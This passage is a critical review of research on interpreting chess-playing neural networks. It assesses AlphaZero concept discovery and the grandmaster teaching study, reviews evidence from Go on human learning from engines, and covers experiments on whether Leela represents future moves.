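Schut and colleagues first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. They used four collections: the presence of particular pieces, the terms of Stockfish's formula, openings, and the Strategic Test Suite, a set of positions sorted by strategic theme. They fitted each vector on some positions and tested it on others, and concluded that the method finds good vectors from little data. For some of Stockfish's terms, however, accuracy on the test positions was between 0 and 0.3, where 1 is perfect. As with the earlier probes, a low score does not prove that the network lacks the concept.

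To test whether the vectors influence play, the researchers pushed the network's activations along a known concept's vector while the network solved puzzles on that concept. They did this only for concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, not for the discovered ones, and reported no comparison with a random vector of the same size. Any sufficiently large push can change which move the network prefers, so without that comparison it is hard to attribute a change in the number of puzzles solved to the concept.

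Outsiders cannot repeat the search for concepts on AlphaZero, so Poupart tried a related approach on Leela in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) and published the code. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Poupart gave it Leela's activations for a starting position together with those for a later position from either a good or an inferior line. Training encouraged one group of features to take the same values for both lines and another group to be active for only one.

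Poupart then fitted a linear probe to tell from the features whether a position came from the good line. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of good positions it finds, was 0.566 with the features meant to differ, 0.537 with those meant to be shared, and 0.578 with both. Random guessing would give about 0.5 if the two kinds of line were equally common. The task is harder than Schut and colleagues' because Poupart's probe had to work in all positions, while a concept vector has to work only where the concept applies. Still, if good and inferior lines differ so little on average, a vector fitted to one search tree could easily reflect a chance pattern in that tree. Poupart illustrated the results with two hand-picked features, one apparently linked to the protection of pieces and the other to threats by rooks, which are both ideas familiar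 to any club player.

Accidental differences of this kind are common when language models explain chess moves. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, showed a model four positions from lines that began with Stockfish's best move and four from lines that began with a weaker one. The model had to write a rule, as a short program, that was true of the first four and false of the others. One rule, that Black has a pawn on d6, separated the examples but had little to do with why one side was better.

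To catch superficial rules, Press and Golubev tested each rule on new positions that included "nearby negatives". These come from a line that starts with the best move but contains a later mistake that loses the advantage. The resulting position looks much like a good one, so a superficial rule tends to fit both. A rule's score is its lowest accuracy across good positions, ordinary negatives and nearby negatives. Eight language models averaged between 3% and 17% when asked directly for explanations, and 17% to 30% when they chose from rules that had first proved useful on 200,000 other positions.

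The inferior lines that depart late from AlphaZero's plan resemble these nearby negatives, but Schut and colleagues used those lines to fit the vectors. It would be a more direct test of whether the vectors capture the purpose of a plan to try them on late departures in new positions and report how often they fail.

### The teachability filter

Schut and colleagues tested whether a concept generalises by trying to teach it to a weaker network. For each candidate vector, they searched for other positions, which they call prototypes of the concept, where AlphaZero's preferred line scores at least as high on the vector as an inferior line at every step.

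A random vector would also have prototypes. If each comparison were a coin toss, the vector would pass all five comparisons in a five-move line for one position in 32, or about 124 of 3,974. The true proportion is probably higher, because successive positions in a line resemble each other. The existence of prototypes therefore doesn't show that they share an idea, and that evidence has to come from the teaching experiment.

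The teacher is the finished AlphaZero network and the student is an earlier version of it. To choose the student, the researchers measured how often its policy and the teacher's had the same first choice on the prototypes, and took the latest version for which this overlap was below 20%. They then trained the student on some of the prototypes, adjusting its parameters to reduce

Σ π_T(a) log(π_T(a) / π_S(a))

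where π_T(a) and π_S(a) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to move a. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies agree. Finally, they measured how often the student's first choice matched the teacher's on prototypes it had not seen.

A student could improve simply because the teacher is much stronger. The researchers therefore trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, using only positions that also contained a meaningful plan. They chose AlphaZero's games over human games because the play is better and the positions are closer to the network's training data. The preprint also describes a comparison with random vectors.

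Schut and colleagues present results for a student taken from AlphaZero after 16,000 training steps. They tested it on prototypes it had not seen, so it could not have memorised the answers. It improved faster on these test positions when trained on the concept's other prototypes than when trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it matched the teacher as often as versions of AlphaZero trained by self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 steps.

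The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the rule that the student's overlap with the teacher must be below 20%, so it does not mean that they tried and failed to teach each of the removed concepts.

The surviving concepts are useful for training, but the experiment doesn't show why. The student taught with prototypes outperformed the student taught with random positions, even when tested on random positions. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the prototypes being unusually instructive in general, perhaps because their plans are clearer or the right move matters more. Evidence that the student learned a specific concept would be a larger advantage on that concept's prototypes than on other positions.

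Teachability is also weak evidence that a concept is new to humans. Kramnik judged that AlphaZero had only a crude grasp of material at 16,000 steps, so the student would benefit from being taught almost anything, including ideas found in beginners' books.

The test also measures whether the student plays the right move, which it could learn to do without recognizing where the concept applies. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing a person's understanding of a machine concept by asking them to predict its value for new examples, such as chess positions. One could give the student network the same task.

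Filtering by teachability also narrows what the method can find, because it removes concepts that a student network cannot learn from examples. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides the concepts that a machine has and people lack into those that people do not yet have and "alien" ones that they could not grasp. A concept that a neural network can learn might still be beyond people, so Schut and colleagues then tested the remaining concepts with grandmasters.

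### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The second filter concerns novelty. Before building it, Schut and colleagues looked for signs that AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games lack. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, ran them through AlphaZero's network, and recorded the activations. This gave two tables for each layer, one for AlphaZero's positions and one for the grandmasters', with a row for each position and a column for each activation.

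Schut and colleagues then computed the rank of each table, which is the number of independent directions among its rows. The rows (1, 0) and (2, 0) have rank 1, because one is a multiple of the other. Adding the row (0, 1) raises the rank to 2. They treated the rank as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts.

| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
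| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Highest possible rank | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

The network's representations of AlphaZero's games have a higher rank than its representations of human games, by 412 at layer 19 and by 227 at layer 23, which is part of the policy head. The researchers therefore searched for concepts in these two layers.

The novelty filter applies the same comparison to individual concepts. From each table, the researchers compute a set of basis directions, from which one can rebuild the activations. They then try to rebuild the concept vector v from k of the human directions u^h and, separately, from k of AlphaZero's directions u^a. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

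min_β ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ^h‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢ^a‖²

where β and γ are the weights that give the best fit, and each sum has k terms. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions fit the concept better.

For example, with two activations and k = 1, suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's direction is (0, 1). The human direction's closest approximation to v is (0.6, 0), which leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64. AlphaZero's direction gives (0, 0.8), with an error of 0.6² = 0.36. The novelty score is the difference, 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

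Schut and colleagues used the same number of directions, k, for both sets of games, since using all the directions would favour AlphaZero's larger set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error at every value of k they tried. This rule would also reject the zero vector, which both sets rebuild perfectly. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Together, the two filters kept about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

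### Is a high novelty score evidence of novelty?

The concept vectors come from lines that AlphaZero's search preferred in positions from its own games. The method gives weight to activations that differ strongly between those lines, and these probably also vary strongly across AlphaZero's games in general. AlphaZero's basis directions are built to capture that variation, so they start with an advantage, although 27.1% of the concepts were still rejected. Without any advantage, and with the sign of the score left to chance, at most about half the concepts should pass, but 72.9% did. The excess could be due to real novelty or to the vectors' origin in AlphaZero's own games.

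One could separate the two by extracting vectors in the same way from grandmaster games, with AlphaZero's search choosing the lines. If most of those vectors fitted the human directions better, the score would mainly reflect which games a vector came from. It would also help to know how many vectors for familiar concepts, such as the bishop pair, pass the filter.

AlphaZero's sample has rank 8,269 and the human sample has rank 7,857, so at least 412 of the directions in AlphaZero's sample are missing from the human one. The human sample may also contain directions that AlphaZero's lacks, but we can't tell by comparing the ranks.

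It is less certain that the extra directions represent knowledge. They could arise just because AlphaZero's games contain a wider variety of positions. Schut and colleagues reply that greater variety would also raise the input rank, which is in fact slightly lower for AlphaZero's games. But the input rank may not reflect variety. There are 736 ways to place one kind of piece on one square, since pawns never stand on the first or last row, and both input ranks are just below that number. Both samples probably contain nearly every such placement, so more varied combinations of pieces would hardly affect the rank. Positions from games of random moves would be a useful comparison. If they also had a higher rank than positions from grandmaster games at layer 19, the rank could not be a measure of chess knowledge.

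The sample size also matters. Schut and colleagues chose 17,184 positions, more than the number of activations in any layer, so that the number of positions would not cap the rank. But the ranks could still have been rising at that sample size, and another 17,184 positions from grandmaster games might add some of the missing directions.

A larger problem is that neither test measures what people know. The "human" directions describe how AlphaZero's network responds to positions from human games. Suppose a grandmaster game reaches a position with a queen sacrifice that neither player notices. If the network detects the sacrifice, its activations add that idea to the human side of the comparison, and the filter may reject a concept that people don't know. The filter could also accept a well-known plan that is rare in the sampled games.

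Schut and colleagues note that selecting positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagree yields complex concepts, but not necessarily ones that are new to people. Any complex concept will be related to general ones that players already know, such as sacrificing material or creating a long-term weakness. They argue that it may still be new in how it applies to particular arrangements of pieces. Describing the concept in words would not show whether it is new, because the available words refer to existing ideas, and their method produces no description anyway. They chose a numerical measure to avoid these judgements. The measure is repeatable, but it shows which sample of games fits a vector better rather than whether people know the idea.

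To help interpret the discovered concepts, the researchers also drew a graph connecting their vectors to those for human concepts. The weight of a connection depends on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. One discovered concept had positive connections to White's advantage in space and to recapturing pieces. This agrees with the researchers' reading of the example positions and places the concept close to familiar ideas. If the concept is new, the new part is when and how AlphaZero combines those ideas, which the graph doesn't show.

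Even a reliable record of what people play would not fully show what they know. A post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, points out that players often notice a familiar idea in a position but reject the move because they overlook something later in the line. The idea would then be missing from their games because they miscalculated, and calculation is the one source of AlphaZero's strength that Schut and colleagues had meant to set aside.

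## Did grandmasters learn something new from these concepts?

In the last part of the AlphaZero study, Schut and colleagues tested whether four of the world's best players could learn the concepts that had passed both filters and apply them in new positions. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the four as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik and Gukesh have held the classical world title, Hou the women's title and Vachier-Lagrave the blitz title. The published results identify the players only by number. Kramnik already knew AlphaZero well because he had studied its games for the earlier probing work.

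### Solve, study, solve again

The study had three phases. In the first, each grandmaster received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, chose a move in every position and described their reasoning. The puzzles were prototypes of the concepts. In the second phase, the player saw the same positions again, now with the line AlphaZero would play and a few variations. The third phase tested the player on new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

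This resembles ordinary chess training, in which a coach sets puzzles on one theme. A coach would normally name the theme, but the grandmasters never learned which puzzles belonged together or what they had in common. Schut and colleagues randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases, so neither set should have been systematically harder.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
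|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, which is one puzzle in 16. It overlooks that the second test had only 15 puzzles.)

Each player studied different concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose for eight of them, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues gave each player different concepts so that they could try as many as possible, because they could not tell in advance which ones people could learn. But since only one player studied each concept, we cannot tell whether a player did badly because the concept was hard to learn or because that particular player had trouble with it.

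### How strong is the statistical evidence?

If the 103 answers were independent, a rise from 25% to 47% would occur by chance about 2% of the time, but they are not, so they contain less information than 103 independent answers would. A player's general strength largely cancels out because it affects both phases, but tiredness during the last phase would lower all of that player's final scores. Puzzles for the same concept are also related because the same vector fits them, so a player who understands one may understand the others.

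Schut and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating each concept as a single observation. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error indicates how much the average would vary across repeats of the study with other concepts and puzzles. The average is right, since 11 more puzzles over 13 concepts is 0.85, but a recalculation shows that the standard error does not fit the other published figures.

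Each concept's gain is a whole number of puzzles. Eight gains are positive, three are zero, two are negative, and they add up to 11. The gains vary least if both declines were of one puzzle, which leaves 13 puzzles to divide among the eight improvements. The most even division is five gains of two puzzles and three gains of one. The calculation is then

sum of squared gains: 5 × 2² + 3 × 1² + 2 × (−1)² = 25

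sum of squared deviations from the average: 25 − 11²/13 = 15.69

standard deviation: √(15.69/12) = 1.14

standard error: 1.14/√13 = 0.32

Any other set of gains that matches the published split has a larger standard error, so the reported 0.12 is less than half the smallest possible value. The 0.12 could be the square of the standard error, since 0.34² is about 0.12, but outsiders can't check this because Schut and colleagues keep the individual answers private.

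With a standard error of 0.12, the average gain would be seven standard errors above zero, which would be very strong evidence of improvement. With a standard error of 0.32, it would be 2.7 standard errors above zero, a result that would occur by chance about 2% of the time. That meets the usual 5% threshold, but it wouldn't if the gains were much more uneven than in this calculation. A cruder test uses only the direction of the changes. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

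Schut and colleagues conclude from the split that people could learn most of the concepts. But a general improvement at this type of puzzle, regardless of the concept, would produce much the same split. Suppose every player had a 25% chance of solving any puzzle before the lessons and a 47% chance afterwards. With four puzzles in each phase, we would expect about 8.1 of the 13 concepts to show a rise, 3.0 no change and 1.9 a fall. The observed numbers were 8, 3 and 2, so the split is not evidence that some concepts were learnable and others were not.

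### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one puzzle from the first phase, White must decide where to develop a bishop on the ninth move. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero puts it on g5. Black then attacks the bishop by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3 after all.

The position is the same as after the grandmaster's choice, except that Black has made an extra pawn move. That pawn was part of the shelter around Black's king, so its advance makes the king easier to attack, even though White seems to have wasted a move.

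The difference matters a few moves later. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black moves a knight to g4, which opens a line for a bishop to attack the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By textbook piece values, White has lost 12 points and won 10 over the whole sequence. Schut and colleagues report that White is still better with Black's pawn on h6 but would be losing if it were on h7.

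The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles in the first phase and two of four in the last. The player may have learned something, but it is less clear what. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a pawn advance is an old idea, but they think combining it with the queen sacrifice may be new. To see why the combination works, a player has to look about five moves ahead and correctly judge two nearly identical final positions, which is largely a matter of calculation.

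The bishop move also has a simpler justification. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* points out that after the natural move, Black gets a good position by exchanging a knight, moving the other knight to h5 and advancing the f-pawn. That advance is less effective with the pawn on h6. A player could therefore choose AlphaZero's move for this familiar reason without seeing the queen sacrifice.

Another puzzle for the same concept looks very different. White makes a quiet queen move to d2 on move 21 and, five moves later, sacrifices the b-pawn in front of White's king. The grandmaster missed this too. After seeing the solution, the player explained that the queen move stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects f4 and supports the later pawn advance, which the player called "not natural". The player explained the move well but didn't mention anything that connects it to the bishop puzzle.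 Schut and colleagues concede that the common element may not be immediately clear.

The fourth grandmaster's results come closest to showing no learning. This player studied four concepts, solving 6 of 16 puzzles beforehand and 7 of 15 afterward. A player whose ability stayed the same, with a 37.5% chance of solving each puzzle, would solve at least 7 of 15 about 31% of the time. Schut and colleagues suggest that uneven puzzle difficulty, concepts that are hard to teach, and overthinking may all have affected the scores. This grandmaster also had the best starting score and may already have known more of what the puzzles required.

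### Could the scores have risen without the concepts?

Schut and colleagues trained a student network on random positions for comparison, but the grandmaster study had no equivalent control group. Nobody studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then took the same final test, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 22-point rise came from the concepts.

Much of the improvement could have come from learning what kind of answer to expect. In the first phase, the players' answers differed from AlphaZero's three times out of four. After seeing the solutions, a player might conclude that the natural move was probably wrong and start looking for odd retreats and sacrifices. This would raise the scores for every concept without the player learning any of them.

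Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, which they call priming. They reply that elite players routinely look for non-obvious moves and are probably harder to prime than weaker players, but they add that the size of the effect is unclear. Their reply is plausible, but the players were presumably looking for such moves in the first phase too, and one of them found none of AlphaZero's 12 solutions. Seeing those solutions could have taught that player a good deal about AlphaZero's style in general.

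The scoring also treats AlphaZero's choice as the only correct answer, so a move that is almost as good counts the same as a blunder. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero tries to play the best move, while people also try to exploit an opponent's limited time, energy or strength. A grandmaster might therefore prefer a slightly weaker move that is harder to answer, and the scoring would count it as wrong. Some of the improvement may also come from grandmasters learning to predict AlphaZero rather than to play better.

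No concept in the study has a definition in words. The researchers describe the one above as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. That would fit many good moves, and they warn that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. They deliberately gave the players no verbal explanations, since a misleading one could have spoiled the lessons, and relied on them to find the pattern themselves. The players commented favourably, calling some moves "clever" and "something new", and one plan a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". But these remarks are about individual moves and plans, and a player can admire a move without recognising a concept that it shares with other positions.

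In the 2025 abstract, Schut and colleagues call this a preliminary study and a proof of concept, and in the article they write that drawing statistical conclusions would take a larger study. In the introduction, however, they present the experiment as validating the hypothesis that AlphaZero has knowledge beyond people's and that people can learn it. The results support a weaker claim, that four elite players agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its solutions to similar puzzles.

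### Do players learn from engines without concept vectors?

There is much more data on what happens when players simply have access to strong programs, and the best of it comes from Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It used the Go program KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the program's best move. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017.

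The study also identified the first novel move in each game, meaning the first to create a sequence nobody had played before. After AI, players made these moves earlier, and the moves were better. Before AI, a novel move scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's index of quality. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09 points, even though the other moves had also improved.

Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had simply memorised the program's moves. About 40% of the moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, and players are unlikely to have memorised these because 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Quality rose even for replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line. These tests make it likely that the players learned something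 they could apply in new positions, which the grandmaster study was also meant to show.

A comparison of play before and after 2016 cannot exclude other causes, but *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study of a natural experiment in Go. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while comparable players with access did. The army players are close to the control group that the grandmaster study lacks.

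Some of the learning is probably imitation. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, the share of human moves that match the choice of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero has risen steeply since 2017. The article suggests that people copy the programs' solutions and keep using them.

In chess, the evidence that neural-network engines improved elite play is weaker. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million moves from the games of each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 seniors from 1985 to 2021. The top players' accuracy rose from the late 1990s, levelled off in the early 2010s and dipped at the end of the decade. The researchers found no significant effect of neural-network engines on the best players so far.

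Chess players had less to gain than Go players, because ordinary chess engines had already overtaken the best humans by the mid-2000s. The analysis also left out the first ten moves of every game as well-known theory, though players do much of their engine preparation on the opening.

Individual cases suggest that AlphaZero affected the style of some players. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in June 2019 that under AlphaZero's influence he had become "a very different player in terms of style". *New In Chess* describes games from that year in which Carlsen pushed the h-pawn towards the opponent's king, as AlphaZero often did. ChessBase's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* reports that this attack with the h-pawn became much more common against the Grünfeld, a popular defence for Black, from 2019, when neural-network engines were coming into wide use. According to the article,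 the idea was not new, but the new engines rated it more highly than the old ones had. This fits the view of Schut and colleagues that AlphaZero's contribution often lies in when and how it applies familiar ideas. They also cite a 2022 paper by González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta, *AlphaZero Ideas*, for raising the question of whether human players were adopting AlphaZero's ideas, but describe such work as preliminary.

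More recent results suggest that the gains have been larger below the top. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, compared classical games from before and after the Covid pandemic. They found that players with a given rating now get the results expected of higher-rated players before the pandemic, and that the difference is larger at lower ratings. They attribute this to new technology that players of all strengths adopted, though other changes during the pandemic could have contributed.

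These players learned by going through games and analysing positions with a program, without concept vectors. So the evidence from Go makes it more believable that the grandmasters learned something, but it also suggests that they might have learned as much from any well-chosen set of AlphaZero's moves. The case for the vectors depends on whether they teach more than ordinary study with an engine does.

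### What would a controlled replication need?

The experiment needs a comparison group that studies AlphaZero's solutions to equally difficult positions that do not share a concept, such as positions that fit a random vector. Both groups would take the same test, with some puzzles for the concept and some unrelated to it. If the vectors capture something specific, the group that studied the concept should do better mainly on the concept's puzzles. If both groups improve equally, the cause is practice or priming.

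Two players could also act as controls for each other. One would study concept A, the other concept B, and both would be tested on A and B before and after. Half of the players should get each set of puzzles first, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets isn't mistaken for learning. Several players should study each concept, to distinguish a hard concept from a struggling player.

The test should include positions in which the natural move is best, because a player who has merely learned to distrust natural moves would lose points on them. A separate engine should score each answer by how much the move reduces the chance of winning, so that good alternatives get credit. The researchers could also ask players to sort new positions by whether the concept applies.

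Such a study would need far more than four people. Suppose the comparison group improved about half as much as the grandmasters did, reaching 36% on the final test, and the concept group reached 47%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold, the study would need about 310 answers per group, even if the answers were independent. At 12 answers per player, that is 26 players per group, and any correlation between answers would raise that number.

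Schut and colleagues chose players at the very top because they suspected that only experts at the limits of human knowledge could learn AlphaZero's concepts, and they think other players might need to be taught differently. There are few world champions, so a larger study would have to recruit ordinary grandmasters and masters. If these players failed to learn the concepts, that would not prove that the best players can't. For a first attempt, researchers could use the puzzles from the grandmaster study, all of which Schut and colleagues have published, and take comparison positions from Leela's games, since AlphaZero's are private.

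## What is the evidence that Leela represents future moves?

Jenner and colleagues investigated whether Leela follows a line of play or only recognises features that tend to make a move good, a question the probes fitted to AlphaZero could not answer. They looked for representations of particular future moves in Leela's network, which anyone can download and alter, and tested whether the choice of the present move depends on them.

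In the example puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6 and then gives mate with a rook on h4. The knight starts on f4, where it blocks the rook on d4 from reaching h4, and Black's pawn on h7 shields the king on h8. Once the knight moves to g6 and the pawn takes it, the rook's path to the king is open. White's queen covers g8, so the king has no escape.

If Leela looks ahead here, it has to represent the rook move somewhere. The researchers expected to find it on d4 or h4, because the network's last step would compute that move's score from those two squares. If they were right, the activation on h4 should affect the score of the knight move, and some part of the network should carry information from h4 to g6. A probe should also be able to identify h4 as the target square of the 3rd move.

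This is a modest notion of look-ahead. Erik Jenner, the study's first author, said in the podcast episode *38.3* (Filan, 2024) that the team would ideally have found a search tree but had to settle for something broader. Their experiments do not show how Leela uses the future move. It might work back from an attractive mate to the move that prepares it, or work forward from each possible first move.

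### How 900,000 puzzles became 22,500

Even strong players choose many moves without calculating, so the researchers wanted positions where rules of thumb fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Software had extracted these from human games and annotated each with its principal variation, which is at least three moves long. At each of the player's turns, only one move keeps the advantage.

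To remove the easy puzzles, they used a much weaker network called Little Demon 2. It is a small convolutional network with 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 as many as Leela's. A puzzle stayed in the collection only if the two networks gave suitable probabilities to the moves of the principal variation. For the example, the conditions are:

| Move | Weak network | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| 1st: White's knight to g6 | at most 10% | at least 50% |
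| 2nd: Black's pawn takes the knight | at least 50% | no condition |
| 3rd: White's rook to h4 | at most 10% | at least 50% |

In longer lines, the conditions on White's moves apply to every move by the player who is solving the puzzle.

The 10% limit removes puzzles that a simple network can solve. The puzzles must also be ones Leela solves, because when it fails, it may be representing any of many wrong lines, and it's unclear which future move to look for. The condition on Black's reply keeps the 3rd move predictable, since White's best continuation would otherwise depend on Black's choice.

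About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original collection. Most of the others were excluded because the weak network solved them. Sandmann and colleagues later applied the same criteria and got 23,601 puzzles, so the procedure is repeatable.

Because of this selection, the figures below measure how strong the effects are where look-ahead is most likely. They cannot show how often Leela looks ahead in a normal game. In a post about the project, Jenner and colleagues report that their first results, on ordinary tactics puzzles, were noisy and often small. The results became cleaner as soon as they discarded the puzzles that the weak network could solve. They adopted this filter partly because it strengthened the effects, but they chose the exact thresholds by looking at puzzles and did not adjust them to improve the results.

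The filter does not make the experiments circular, however, because it uses only the networks' outputs and does not require the activation on h4 to matter. Thousands of puzzles would also have passed the filter if Leela had found every solution by rules of thumb.

The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the 1st and 2nd moves have the same target square, from 47% to 83%. The two squares match when the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it, as on g6 in the example. The weak network probably misses sacrifices more often than other moves, so the filter keeps more of them. All the experiments gave weaker results on puzzles where the two squares differ, and one result disappeared there.

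### A small change that spoils the mate

Activation patching required an altered version of each position. The researchers again used the weak network to find changes that would matter to a network that looks ahead but make little difference to one that relies on simple rules.

For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred altered positions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one of the other pieces to an empty square. It then discarded the illegal positions and applied three tests to the rest.

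Leela had to give the original best move a probability below 10% in the altered position, because patching is only informative if the change spoiled the move. The weak network's log odds for that move could fall by no more than 0.2, which is a drop from 5% to about 4.1%, for example. This excluded obvious changes, such as an enemy pawn that attacks the square where the knight lands. The difference between Leela's estimated probabilities of winning and losing could not improve by more than 0.1. A larger improvement often meant that another move had become very strong, for instance because the player could now take the opponent's queen.

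From the positions that remained, the program chose the one in which the weak network's move probabilities changed least.

In the example, the altered square is h6. The change is almost certainly an added pawn, because a pawn already on h6 would have stopped the rook from giving mate from h4. With the extra pawn, White can still sacrifice the knight on the 1st move and move the rook to h4 on the 3rd, but the pawn blocks the rook's check.

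### Patching the 3rd-move target square

In every puzzle, the researchers replaced the activations at each square in each layer, one at a time, with those from the altered position, and recorded how far the log odds of the correct move fell.

In the early layers, the altered square has the largest effect because the inputs differ only there. In the late layers, the 1st-move target square has the largest effect because the network is designed so that the move's score depends directly on that square. Surprisingly, the 3rd-move target square has a strikingly large effect in the middle layers.

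At layer 10, patching the 3rd-move target square reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 13%. For comparison, the researchers set aside the altered square and the two target squares, took the largest effect among the remaining squares in each puzzle, and averaged those effects. The average was a reduction of 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%. This is a demanding comparison, because it uses the largest of about 61 values in every puzzle, while the 3rd-move target square is fixed in advance. The margins of error are 0.04 for the first average and 0.01 for the second, so chance cannot explain the difference.

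The effects behind these averages vary widely between puzzles. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles show practically no effect even after filtering. The researchers looked at some of these and thought they could explain each one, but Jenner conceded that this perhaps should not convince readers. Where there is an effect, it is often large. In several of the experiments, the probability of the best move often drops from 50% or 60% to about 10%.

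The value head's estimate of the chance of winning shows the same pattern as the policy head's choice of move. The two heads share the main body of the network, so this is not independent confirmation, but it does suggest that the information on the 3rd-move target square concerns how good the position is as well as which move to play.

Two findings did not fit the simple idea that Leela represents each move in a line of play on the squares that move involves. The squares of the 2nd move did not have comparable importance, perhaps because the opponent's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or because hiding the best reply doesn't make the 1st move look any worse. Leela also seems to store most of the information on target squares and little on source squares, and the researchers do not know why.

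The order in which the squares become important agrees with how the policy develops in the example. Sandmann and colleagues studied this puzzle with the logit lens, which passes a layer's activations through the final output head to find the top-ranked move at that layer. The top-ranked move changes several times in the first few layers. From layer 4 to layer 8 (layers are numbered 0 to 14), it is a rook move to c4 that attacks Black's queen.

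| After layer | Knight to g6 | Rook to c4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 10.8% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 35.3% | 1.0% |
| 12 | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 13 | 33.2% | 0.3% |
| 14 (output) | 70.7% | 0.2% |

Between layers 10 and 12, the knight move's probability rises from 16.2% to 53.1%, just after the layer where patching the 3rd-move target square has an effect of 1.88. We would expect this if information about the mate reaches g6 in layers 11 and 12. But this does not explain why the largest single rise comes in the final layer, and one puzzle is weak evidence.

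The results on some of the other puzzles may have a simpler explanation. If the 3rd move is a capture, an enemy piece already stands on its target square. An undefended piece is important in the current position, and a network could use that fact without representing its capture as a future move. This explanation fails in the example because h4 is empty. It would help to see the patching results separately for puzzles where the 3rd move goes to an empty square.

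### A head that connects the 3rd move to the 1st

If h4 holds information about the mate, some part of the network has to bring it to g6, where it can affect the score of the knight move. The researchers looked for that part by patching the output of each of Leela's 360 attention heads in turn. One head, L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12), had a much larger average effect than any other.

Before normalisation, the main term of the weight that a head computes for a pair of squares is

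s = (W_Q h_r) · (W_K h_s)

where h_r and h_s are the 768 activations on the receiving and sending squares, and W_Q and W_K are matrices that reduce each list to 32 numbers. The dot product is large when the two reduced lists match. The network then rescales the results so that the weights of everything one square receives add up to 1.

In L12H12, the weight from the 3rd-move target square to the 1st-move target square (h4 to g6 in the example) is often large. In 29.8% of the puzzles, it is the largest of all 4,096 weights. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time" because the information passes from a later move to an earlier one.

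To test this, they set only that weight, one of about 1.5 million, to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights in L12H12 to zero together had much less effect. But in most puzzles, removing the single weight had an effect smaller than 1.5, so L12H12 cannot be the only route.

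As with any ablation, part of the damage may have nothing to do with chess, since g6 receives less total information than it ever does in normal play. The comparison with the other 4,095 weights only partly addresses this, because just 63 of them bring information to g6. The rest bring information to other squares. The knight move's score depends on the final activations of g6 and f4, and the other squares have only two layers after layer 12 in which to influence those activations. The small effect of ablating the remaining weights is therefore less surprising than it first appears.

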